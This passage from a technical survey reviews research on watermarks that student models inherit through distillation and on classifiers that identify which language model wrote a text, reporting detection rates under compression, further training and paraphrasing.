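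The 2024 test depended much more on the teacher. It did best with students of Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated 92% of their two-word contexts, and poorly with students of gpt-oss-120B, which repeated 65%. The students of the three alternative teachers trained for eight passes instead of three, so their rates cannot be compared directly with those for the default teacher.

### Auditing the wrong subject

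WM-Basin works only if the tester asks about the subject the student learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues took 100 students distilled on problems from the OpenR1-Math collection and tested them with questions from five sources. For each source, they rebuilt the references and the probe from the same kind of material. They again measured detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Questions | WM-Basin, *k* = 1 | 2024 test, *k* = 1 | WM-Basin, *k* = 3 | 2024 test, *k* = 3 |
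|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100% | 49% | 83% | 12% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74% | 49% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 14% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

On chat questions the test does no better than guessing, and even switching from harder to easier maths removes most of its power. A negative result is therefore no evidence about subjects the tester did not try. On programming questions at *k* = 1, the older test did better.

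Detection also depends on the wording of the prompt. In the main experiment, the tester used the same standing instruction as the developer had used in training ("You are a math teacher…"), which a real tester would have to guess. With a neutral instruction and questions from the same collection, WM-Basin detected 45% of students at *k* = 3 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It detected 88% with the matching instruction in the temperature experiment.

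### When only some of the traces are marked

Chang and colleagues also replaced some of the 1,900 marked traces with clean ones from the same teacher. At *k* = 3, WM-Basin detected more than 90% of students when three quarters of the traces were marked. It performed at chance when 10% or fewer were marked. Detection also depended on the size of the LoRA add-on. WM-Basin detected all students trained with the default rank of 512, which is large, but only 16% of those trained with rank 16, which is closer to what many developers use.

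The 10% result seems to contradict the 2024 study by Sander and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect. The 2024 study's closed-access test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ with about the same share of watermarked training text, and it did so without access to that text.

| | 2024 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Green list, δ = 3, *k* = 2 | TextSeal, *k* = 3 |
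| Training text | 100,000 instruction–answer pairs | 1,900 maths traces |
| Marked text at a 10% share | About 1.4 million tokens | 190 traces, perhaps 0.6 million tokens |
| Training method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| Test | Counts green tokens | Compares gradients |
| Reported result | Average p-value of one student | Share of 50 students detected |

The change of test is probably not the main reason. Chang and colleagues also ran the 2024 test on the new students, and it detected at most 2% of them whatever share of the traces was marked, even all of them. The new conditions made detection much harder. The new student's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows 3.5 × 10¹⁵ three-token windows, compared with about a billion two-token windows in 2024, which means that far fewer of them recur. The 2024 green list also strongly biased every token choice, and maths leaves fewer choices to bias.

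Chang and colleagues varied the marked share only at *k* = 3. WM-Basin might do much better on a mixture with a shorter window, but they did not test this. Its high detection rates so far apply to students trained mostly on marked traces.

### Compressing the student

Developers often compress a model before release. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, and *pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero. Chang and colleagues applied both to 100 students and tested them again, this time at *k* = 3 and a false positive rate of 1%.

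| Compression | Accuracy on GSM8K | Detected by WM-Basin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 95% |
| 8-bit quantization | 70.0% | 99% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 77.3% | 94% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 57.6% | 82% |
| 4-bit quantization (nf4) | 41.2% | 79% |
| 4-bit quantization (int4) | 45.4% | 25% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 28.9% | 26% |

Mild compression left the trace intact, while stronger compression damaged both the trace and the student. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the basin. They found that every kind of compression moved the weights at least a thousand times further perpendicular to the watermark direction than along it. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost any movement is nearly perpendicular to a given direction.

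Studies differ on how well watermarks that owners build into their own models' weights survive compression. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that quantization hardly affected the schemes it tested. But in *MarkTune* (2025), the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 96% to 75% after 8-bit quantization and to 84% after 20% pruning. Whether a watermark survives compression thus depends on the watermark and the test, and the results for WM-Basin need not hold for other inherited watermarks.

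### Training the student further

A developer can also keep training the student on clean data. Chang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on 1,900 traces about programming and science, and on 1,206 maths traces in eight languages. They also tried GRPO, a *reinforcement learning* method in which the student writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the ones that earn higher rewards. The rates below are for 1% false positives.

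| Further training | WM-Basin, *k* = 1 | 2024 closed test, *k* = 1 | WM-Basin, *k* = 3 | 2024 closed test, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, programming and science | 1% | 15% | 1% | 3% |
| Supervised, multilingual maths | 16% | 34% | 4% | 5% |
| Reinforcement, grade-school maths | 100% | 42% | 93% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, logic puzzles | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, following instructions | 100% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

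Supervised training on fewer than 2,000 clean traces was enough to defeat WM-Basin, and it raised the students' average accuracy on GSM8K by one to seven points. A developer might train a model this way for commercial reasons, without thinking of a watermark. The 2024 test performed better than WM-Basin at *k* = 1 but also missed most students.

The trace survived reinforcement learning, but the training was very light. It moved the weights by a total distance of 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for supervised training, and raised average GSM8K accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Each reinforcement result is based on only 10 to 20 students. At 0.1% false positives and *k* = 3, WM-Basin detected about half of these students. It is not known whether a trace would survive the long reinforcement runs that commercial developers use.

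Chang and colleagues argue that supervised training only hides the watermark from the student's text and leaves it in the weights. When they ran the 2024 open-access test on the student's own training traces, it still detected 82–100% of these students at 1% false positives. Their appendix interprets this more cautiously, as evidence that the student remembers those particular traces, not that it still has the watermark's general preferences. On new prompts, the test's detection rate dropped by 41 to 87 points. An owner who kept the traces could still build a strong case if the developer releases the weights.

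Other kinds of mark also often fade with further training, but how far they fade depends on what carries the mark and what the new training changes. *SLIM* (2026) tested a mark carried by individual training sequences and found that supervised fine-tuning weakened it, while reinforcement learning from human feedback barely changed it. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every watermark built into the weights of Llama-2-7B faded during further training on web text, including a green list that the model had learned by distillation. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark remained detectable after continued training in student models that had learned from a teacher's scores instead of its text.

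### Rewriting the traces first

The 2024 study had suggested that a developer could paraphrase marked text before training on it. Chang and colleagues tested this by having another model rewrite the reasoning in each trace mildly, moderately or aggressively. They trained 20 students at each level of rewriting. At *k* = 3 and a lenient false positive rate of 5%, WM-Basin detected 90% of students after mild rewriting, 5% after moderate rewriting and none after aggressive rewriting.

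Students trained on the rewritten traces had an average accuracy above 77% on GSM8K at every strength, compared with 68–69% for students trained on the original watermarked traces. Rewriting requires the developer to run one more pass over the data with a paraphrasing model.

Even open access helped only partly. The 2024 open-access test detected 55% of students after moderate rewriting and 10% after aggressive rewriting when it used the teacher's original traces, which are all an owner could have kept. With the rewritten traces, it detected 100% and 55%, but only the developer has those.

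## Marks designed to be inherited

Companies adopted watermarks to label text, and student models learn them only as a side effect. The long windows that protect a watermark from theft also make it harder to learn. A provider that mainly wants to catch unauthorised distillation can instead choose a mark because students will learn it.

### Early marks for text services

CATER, which He, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to protect companies that sell text generation online. It replaces certain words with synonyms chosen according to the grammar of the surrounding words. A model that imitates the service learns the same choices. Zhao and colleagues instead added a faint wave with a secret frequency to the probabilities that language classifiers return, in 2022, and to the next-token probabilities of text generators, in 2023. The owner then looked for a wave of that frequency in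 a suspect model's outputs.

In both approaches, the false positive rate depends on how models not trained on the marked text behave, so the design alone does not determine it. A synonym test has to assume how often ordinary text uses each synonym, and the 2024 radioactivity study found that a small error in that assumption can cause a false alarm. A wave test measures how far a peak stands out from the background noise, and someone has to test unmarked models to learn how often noise alone produces such a peak. Green lists avoid this problem because the owner draws the key at random, which sets the probability that a token is on the list by chance.

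### Choosing tokens with a proxy student

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) kept the green list but changed how strongly the teacher favours each token. They call their mark a fingerprint, but it is a watermark because it is deliberate and has a secret key.

An ordinary green list adds the same amount δ to the score of every green token. Much of this is wasted on tokens that a student considers very unlikely, because making them slightly more probable hardly raises the student's total probability of writing a green token. The provider would do better to favour green tokens that the student already finds plausible. It doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a *proxy student*, a small open model, as a stand-in. At each step, the software

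1. hashes the window with the key to get a green list,
2. runs the proxy on the text so far and reads its probability *q*(*v*) for every token *v*,
3. adds up the proxy's probabilities for all green tokens to get a total, *L*,
4. adds λ*q*(*v*)(1 − *L*) to the teacher's score for each green token and subtracts λ*q*(*v*)*L* from its score for each red one, where λ sets the strength of the mark, and
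5. draws the next token from the teacher's adjusted probabilities.

The formula comes from asking how training on a token would change *L*. Training on token *v* moves the proxy's weights in the direction that makes *v* more probable, which is the gradient of ln *q*(*v*). Another direction, the gradient of *L*, would raise the green total fastest. The dot product of the two,

Δ(*v*) = ∇ln *q*(*v*) · ∇*L*,

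estimates how much one small training step on *v* would raise *L*. Savani and colleagues had used the same kind of calculation in 2025 to choose tokens that make a student worse at its task.

Computing Δ exactly would require a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that training can change each token's score independently and equally easily. Under this assumption, Δ(*v*) reduces to the expressions in step 4, apart from a constant that does not affect sampling. They prove that the assumption holds exactly if only the proxy's last layer is trainable. It is an approximation when all layers are trained.

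Suppose "overcast" and "windy" are green in the weather sentence, and the proxy gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1. Then *L* is 0.4, and the adjustments are −0.24λ for "grey", +0.18λ for "overcast" and +0.06λ for "windy". "Overcast" gets three times the bonus of "windy", whereas a green list would give both the same bonus.

The two methods differ most when one token is almost certain. The next table assumes a choice between one red and one green token, a temperature of 1 and a proxy that agrees with the teacher. The strengths are δ = 6 and λ = 140, which Xu and colleagues used because both reduce the teacher's accuracy by about the same amount.

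| Red token's original probability | With a green list | With the proxy method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 71% | 99.9% |

The proxy method alters the teacher's output more than the green list does where several next tokens are plausible, but it leaves nearly certain tokens unchanged. In a maths solution, these include most of the digits.

### Detecting a student unlike the proxy

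Xu and colleagues tested the method on grade-school maths (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short Python programs (MBPP). The proxy was always a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was either the same model or a Llama model of the same size. In the main experiments, they trained the students with LoRA and used γ = 0.5 and a two-token window for the green lists.

The tester measures *g*, the average probability that the student gives to green tokens, over *n* contexts that all end in different windows. With closed access, *g* is the share of green tokens among single tokens that the student samples. The p-value is

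p = exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²).

This upper limit holds for any innocent model, but it is conservative. When 51% of 10,000 tokens are green, it gives 0.14, while the ordinary binomial formula gives 0.023.

The most realistic test used closed access and a Llama student, without any of the student's training text. For each method, the team trained 100 students on marked maths answers and another 100 on unmarked ones for comparison. With the cut-off set so that no unmarked student was flagged, the test detected 55% of the proxy method's students and 24% of the green-list students. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with the proxy mark and 66% with the green-list mark.

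On OASST1 and MBPP, the proxy method also gave lower p-values than the green list at the same text quality, whether or not the student matched the proxy. Quality was measured by the probability the unmarked teacher assigned to the text for conversations, and by passing tests for programs. A mismatch between student and proxy probably matters little because the formula uses only the proxy's probabilities, and different language models tend to assign high probability to the same words. But when the tester had the student's training text, the proxy method was no better than the green list for Llama students on GSM8K, or for either student on MBPP.

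Both marks lower the teacher's accuracy. It solved about 80% of the maths problems at milder strengths, and its score was at least 13 points lower at the settings used in the detection test. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers to customers who seem to be copying the model, so the student's training text may mix marked and unmarked answers. In their experiments with such mixtures, the proxy method left the stronger trace, except when the marked share was small and both traces were weak.

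The "unsupervised" tests were also easier than a real investigation, because the tester's texts answered the same questions as the student's training text. The team compared their proxy method only with green lists. It is unclear whether it would beat Gumbel-max and TextSeal at equal quality, because those leave traces without changing the teacher's average probabilities.

### A preference hidden in scores

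A developer can train a student model with reinforcement learning by using another company's model as a judge to score the student's answers. The judge returns only numerical scores, so the student never trains on the judge's text and can't inherit an ordinary watermark from it. *Radioactive Feedback* describes a way to put the watermark in the scores.

The judge's owner registers a pattern of four preferences, each between two acceptable ways of answering. For two small students, these concerned the form of the answer, such as double or single quotation marks in Python, or "Therefore" or "So" in the closing paragraph. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, they concerned the method of solution, such as solving geometry problems with or without coordinates. Each question involves only one preference. For answers that deserve at least 60 points out of 100, the judge adds five points if they match the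 preference and subtracts five if they take the other option.

Five points can matter a great deal because GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in these experiments, compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose 16 answers all deserve 80 points, and half of them end with "Therefore". The marked scores are 85 and 75. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these scores into +1 and −1. It would produce the same two numbers if half the answers had scored 100 and the other half zero. When answers differ widely in quality, the preference has less influence, and it cannot reverse the order of two answers that are more than ten points apart.

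The team compared each student with one trained on ordinary scores, measuring how much more often its correct answers matched the pattern. A single preference raised the share of matching answers by 6 to 65 percentage points, depending on the student and the test questions. With all four preferences, the increase was 8 to 15 points across nine pairings of student and judge. The increase also appeared on six sets of problems that the larger student had not trained on. The mark did little harm to the students' accuracy, which changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

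To detect the mark, a tester asks the suspect model up to 2,000 questions. Each correct answer counts as +1 if it matches the pattern and −1 if it takes the other option, and all other answers count as zero. The tester then compares the model's average score with those of 100 reference models that started from the same base model but never received marked scores. Half of the reference models were trained on scores that favoured unrelated preferences. All eight marked students scored between 6.6 and 8.3 points per 100 questions, while no reference model scored above 1.5. None of 40 control models from other families crossed the threshold. Even 400 questions were enough to separate the marked students from the reference models.

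Each detection has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 reference models. Stronger evidence would require more reference models, and each set of 100 took 16 to 20 million scored answers to train. The tester also has to know which base model the suspect started from. The eight marked students represent only two patterns, with four training runs for each.

The team argues that the trace identifies the registered pattern because the same answers scored lower under other patterns, but the lower scores mostly follow from how the score is calculated. Reversing all four preferences turns every +1 into −1, so any model that scores high under one pattern must score equally low under its opposite, whatever the cause. A proper test would train students on different patterns and check whether each matched its own. Four two-way preferences also allow only 16 patterns, and the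 team requires any two owners' patterns to differ in at least two places, which limits the scheme to eight owners.

The preferences largely survived ordinary further training. After 1,024 steps of supervised training on general conversations, Llama's preference for one closing word fell from 44 to 39 points on GSM8K and from 65 to 58 on another maths set. The larger student's preferences for solution methods stayed at about 15 points. Further reinforcement learning with unmarked scores left Llama's preference almost unchanged and raised the larger student's to 19 points.

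A developer who knows the preferences can remove the mark. Rewarding the opposite choices for 2,048 steps cut the larger student's shift to 1.8 points. Training on examples split evenly between the two options cut it to 7.2 points.

These marks seem to last longer than the watermarks in distilled reasoning models, which WM-Basin could rarely detect after further supervised training. However, the persistence figures are differences from an unmarked student that received the same further training, so they do not measure how many students a tester would still detect as marked.

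### A habit of asking questions

A provider can also mark how its model behaves in conversation. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end every answer with a question about the user's purpose. In one experiment, a small Qwen student trained on such answers ended 450 of 452 test answers with a question mark. A student trained on ordinary answers did so 23 times.

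The main experiment used Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher and 63 students of about a billion parameters each, from three other model families. Besides the constant questions, the team tried two milder marks that affected only about a fifth of the training answers. One was the same closing question, and the other was a sentence of conditional advice, often beginning with a phrase like "Worth noting". The students trained with LoRA on 3,009 answers, then answered 561 new questions without any special instruction. A separate model judged whether each answer showed the habit, and it mostly agreed with three human raters on a sample of 200.

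| Mark | Teacher | Gemma student | OLMo student | Qwen student | Students trained without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after every answer | 91% | 81% | 74% | 41% | 0–1.7% |
| Question after a fifth of answers | 18% | 16% | 32% | 16% | 0–1.7% |
| Advice in a fifth of answers | 17% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 1.5–1.8% |

Every student family inherited every mark. OLMo produced questions almost twice as often as the teacher had in the training text. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small student cannot learn which prompts call for a question and therefore produces them at random. That would explain the rates near 18% in the other two families, but not OLMo's 32%.

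The gaps are large enough to detect with a few hundred questions, but it is hard to know how often a model not trained on marked text would show the same habits. Many chatbots already end answers with a follow-up question. The students in the experiment started as *base models*, which have had little or no training as assistants, so their rates without the mark were close to zero. Yang and colleagues chose them partly because a model already trained as an assistant might have similar habits. Without a random key to determine the chance rate, a tester would have to estimate it from comparable models, as in the early synonym tests.

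The habit is also visible to the developer, who could delete closing questions from the training text with a simple filter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the advice to be harder to remove. They tested persistence only against a developer who paraphrases the prompts before sending them to the teacher. Paraphrasing reduced the teacher's rate from 91% to 60%, and the students' rates fell to 48% for Gemma, 55% for OLMo and 18% for Qwen. They did not test rewriting the answers or training the students further, which are the more obvious ways to remove the mark.

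Users may not object to the habit. Twenty people rated conversations with different versions of the teacher, and the marked versions' average ratings were within 0.2 points of the unmarked version's on a five-point scale. The study was designed to rule out a full-point difference, so it could have missed a smaller one.

### Watermarked test questions

Document owners can also use inheritance. Researchers compare language models on public test questions, which often end up in training data and inflate the scores. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) proposed watermarking the questions before publishing them.

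They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions with a green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 4, *k* = 2) and a different key for each set. One science question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, three existing Llama models scored about the same on the rewritten version as on the original and ranked in the same order.

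The team then tested inheritance in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns language from raw text, instead of in fine-tuning. They trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During the middle half of training, they replaced 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 batches of text with the watermarked questions and their answers. Each replacement batch covered all three sets. They then ran the finished models on the questions in reading mode. The table gives the p-value for each set and, in brackets, the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

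| Batches of test questions | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU subset (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 10⁻³ (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

Four batches, only 0.04% of the training data, left strong evidence for the largest set, while the smallest set needed eight batches. The evidence also grew with the model's gain in score. Smaller models memorised less and needed more batches for the same gain. Models with 135 million, 360 million and one billion parameters gained about six points on the MMLU questions after 16, 8 and 4 batches respectively, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for all three.

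A longer window helped here, although it weakens the trace in ordinary distillation. With 16 batches on ARC-Easy, about 53% of the model's predictions were green at every window length. The test scores each combination of window and predicted token only once, so longer windows gave it more predictions to score, with 5,000 at *k* = 0, 28,000 at *k* = 1 and 47,000 at *k* = 2. The p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶ at *k* = 0 to 10⁻²⁶ at *k* = 1 and 10⁻³⁹ at *k* = 2. The windows do not need to recur in other text, because the tester has the exact questions and the model saw them repeatedly.

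The method suits accidental leaks best. A developer who wanted to cheat could rewrite the questions or train the model to predict only the answers, as is common in supervised fine-tuning. With answer-only training, the model never learns to reproduce the watermarked wording. Sander and colleagues also used the same tokenizer for the rewriting model and the tested models, and a different one would leave fewer tokens to score. The largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens, compared with 10 billion in the experiments, so the same number of repetitions would be a far smaller share of their data. The experiments do not show how much this would weaken the trace.

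### Rewriting other documents

An author or publisher could mark a novel, an article or a program in the same way before releasing it. A December 2025 study by Fernandez and colleagues examined how well language models can add a watermark to existing texts by rewriting them. In one example, a small Llama model rewrote a page of *A Christmas Carol*, and the detector found the mark with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. But the rewrite lost the pun in Scrooge's joke to the ghost, "There's more of gravy than of grave about you", which became a remark about "gristle" and "flesh". A publisher might accept such changes in a manual but not in a novel.

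Larger models preserve the meaning better but usually leave a weaker mark, because their word choices have less entropy. This trade-off is most severe for code. When Llama-3.3-70B rewrote short Python functions at a temperature of 1, 92% still passed their tests, but the detector caught essentially none of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When an 8-billion-parameter model did so at a temperature of 1.4, only 71% of the functions worked, and 29% of those had a detectable mark.

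It helps to rewrite long texts one part at a time. When a model rewrote 4,000-token passages in one go, it shortened them to 70% of their length, and the typical p-value was 10⁻²⁵. When it rewrote them in 500-token parts, with the preceding parts as context, they kept 86% of their length and the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

These p-values measure the mark in the document, not in a model trained on it. Results on the test questions suggest that detecting the mark in a trained model is much harder. ARC-Challenge has 64,000 tokens, about as many as a short novel, and four batches of it gave a p-value of only 0.06. Some watermarks cannot show that a model was trained on marked text, even if they label text well. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of WaterMax, which generates several unmarked versions of each short chunk and keeps the one that happens to score highest.

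## How classifiers tell which model wrote a text

Every mark described so far works only if an owner added it in advance. If nobody did, a tester has to rely on the model's fingerprint. Researchers measure how distinctive fingerprints are by training a classifier to tell several models' answers apart.

### The classification task

Researchers give several models the same prompts and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train a classifier on most of the answers and test it on the rest. The prompts have to be the same because otherwise the classifier could tell the models apart by subject, for example if one model had written all the recipes.

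If five models all wrote alike, no classifier could do better than guessing, which is right one time in five. Accuracy above that level shows that the models' output distributions differ. Suppose one model starts 40% of its answers with "Certainly" and another starts 10% that way. Someone who sees only the first word should guess the first model when that word is "Certainly" and the second model otherwise. This is right for 40% of the first model's answers and 90% of the second's, or 65% of an equal mix.

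With *N* models, the best possible accuracy is

(1/*N*) Σ max p*ᵢ*(*y*),

where p*ᵢ*(*y*) is the probability that model *i* writes the text *y*, the maximum is over the models, and the sum runs over all possible texts. For two models this equals (1 + *D*)/2. *D* is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of texts. In the example, *D* is 0.3. A real classifier misses some differences, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit for *D*.

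### Five chat models from 2024

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was LLM2Vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that picks one of the candidate models. The five chat models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

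| Models compared | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five large chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four small open chat models from different families | 96.3% | 25% |
| Base versions of those four | 87.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |

Models from one family are much harder to separate, presumably because they share most of their training. The hardest pair was the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with 63.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The lower figure for base models suggests that chat training adds to the signature. But the base models were continuing web pages instead of answering questions, so the two rows are not strictly comparable.

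The classifiers also worked on prompts from other sources. For each of four prompt collections, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the small open chat models' responses and tested it on responses to the other three collections. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. The classifiers had therefore learned patterns that recur in the models' writing across many subjects.

Classifiers reached about 50% accuracy from the first token alone, because models tend to open their answers in different ways. Accuracy rose with longer extracts up to about 256 tokens, then levelled off.

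### Taking the signature apart

To find out where the signature lies, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the answers and trained a new classifier each time. These are the results for the five large chat models.

| Change to the answers | What the classifier can still use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | Words in their original order | 95.1% |
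| Words also shuffled | Which words occur, and how often | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead | Which letters occur, and how often | 39.1% |
| All text replaced by "xxx" | Headings, lists, bold type and other formatting | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | Content and arrangement | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | Content and arrangement | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | Main points | 58.1% |

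Classifiers can still identify the model almost as well from shuffled words, which preserve only word counts, so the signature does not depend mainly on grammar or the order of the argument. Shuffling the letters leaves accuracy only slightly above chance, so letter frequencies are not an important source either. The length of the answers may partly explain the accuracy that remains.

A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, which confirmed the importance of words. Its most useful clues included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other models.

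Classifiers can use formatting as well as words, and formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy. But they don't need formatting. When Sun and colleagues asked the small open models for plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Classifiers can still identify the model after its answers are paraphrased or translated, so they don't need the exact wording. Sun and colleagues conclude that the signature also lies in the meaning. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the 91% accuracy suggests, because the paraphrasing model had no instruction to change the layout, length or order of the points. Summarizing the answers removes most of these cues, and accuracy drops to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times chance, so the models do seem to differ in the content of their answers.

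In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) separated wording from layout more cleanly. They used eight models from different families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A simple classifier that combined several kinds of evidence named the correct model for 81.4% of the original answers. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when the answers were paraphrased, to 67.0% when they were stripped of formatting, punctuation, capitalization and their opening and closing words, and to 55.9% when both were done. Much of the evidence that survives paraphrasing is therefore in these surface features, but a substantial part is not.

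All these classifiers were trained on text changed in the same way as the test text. The figures therefore show how much information about the source model remains after the change, but not how well a classifier trained only on ordinary answers would do on paraphrased ones.

### The model or the sampler

A model's text depends on its next-token probabilities and on how the software picks tokens from them. To test which of the two makes a model's text identifiable, Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer prompts with four sampling methods and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. The classifiers did best at distinguishing ordinary sampling from always taking the most probable token, but their accuracy was only 59.6%, against 50% by chance. For five temperatures between 0 and 1, accuracy was 37.9%, against 20% by chance.

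Sampling settings therefore leave a faint trace, at least in this one model, but the differences between models are much larger. The signature comes mainly from the model's own distribution, so a developer cannot remove it by changing the temperature. A conventional watermark, by contrast, is added only during sampling. A student model can also learn the signature from sampled text, as Sun and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on other models' answers.

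### Simple features came first

Classifiers can find these signatures without using large language models. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied a method that scholars use to identify human authors. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech (such as an adjective followed by a noun) and gave the counts to a standard classifier built from decision trees.

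On one collection of texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, the classifier's *F1 scores* were 0.88 for people, 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. An F1 score combines the share of a writer's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The texts were about 300 to 500 words long, and McGovern and colleagues warned that shorter ones might not contain enough evidence.

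They also found that models in one family often had similar fingerprints. Llama models of all sizes used parts of speech in nearly the same proportions, though BigScience's models differed more. Classifiers trained to separate human from machine text did not do measurably worse on new subjects, but they missed many more machine texts when the model that wrote them was not represented in the training data.

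### New models and new versions

More recent models are still easy to tell apart if the classifier has trained on the same versions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Sun and colleagues on texts of about 90 to 220 words from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained the classifier on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews from the oldest of four versions in each family. Then they tested it on new kinds of text, other versions, or both. For new kinds of text they used patents and answers from a question site, and they also told the models to adopt a persona.

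ATLAS, their own method, works differently from an ordinary classifier. For each family, Ko and colleagues train a LoRA add-on that makes one small language model better at predicting that family's text. To attribute a new text, the software

1. computes the probability of each token under every family's add-on,
2. scores each family by how well it predicts the token compared with its rivals, with a cap so that a few unusual tokens cannot decide the result, and
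3. averages the scores over the text and picks the highest.

| Test texts | Method of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both new | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a family's versions clearly have something in common. But fingerprints change between releases, so a classifier goes out of date much faster than a watermark key. For reliable results, a tester needs samples from the right version, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

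Some current models can recognise others without any such training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed five models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked who had written it, with no examples and no list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models by 11 laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. For the other eight laboratories, its accuracy was 35.1%, still the highest of the five models.

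Fable 5.2 rarely named the exact model. It did so for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one text in 1,792 by models released in 2026. This probably reflects its training data rather than how much the models differ, because the internet contains far more text by and about older models. The result also depends on which model judges the texts. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the laboratory for only 58.8% of the texts by the three largest laboratories' models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 28.7%.

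The judges also had to explain their answers, and the better judges described the styles of the large laboratories' models in similar terms. They noted that GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before the last "and" in a list. Claude models have a dry wit, end their texts quietly and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use many adjectives and invent named sources for news articles.

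### Many candidates, short texts and narrow tasks

Accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows, especially if the texts are short. Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, studied 108 versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different Reddit forum. They used at most 75 tokens of each comment. Their best classifier found 43% of each model's comments, and 46% of its attributions were correct. The right model was among its first ten guesses about 70% of the time. When it could decline to answer, 87% of its attributions were correct, but it found only 27% of the comments.

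These results are impressive, since random guessing among 108 models is right less than 1% of the time. But the task was easier than telling apart 108 models that write about the same things, because the models did not answer the same prompts and each had learned the vocabulary of its own forum. For example, a comment about stock options points to the investment forum whatever the model's style.

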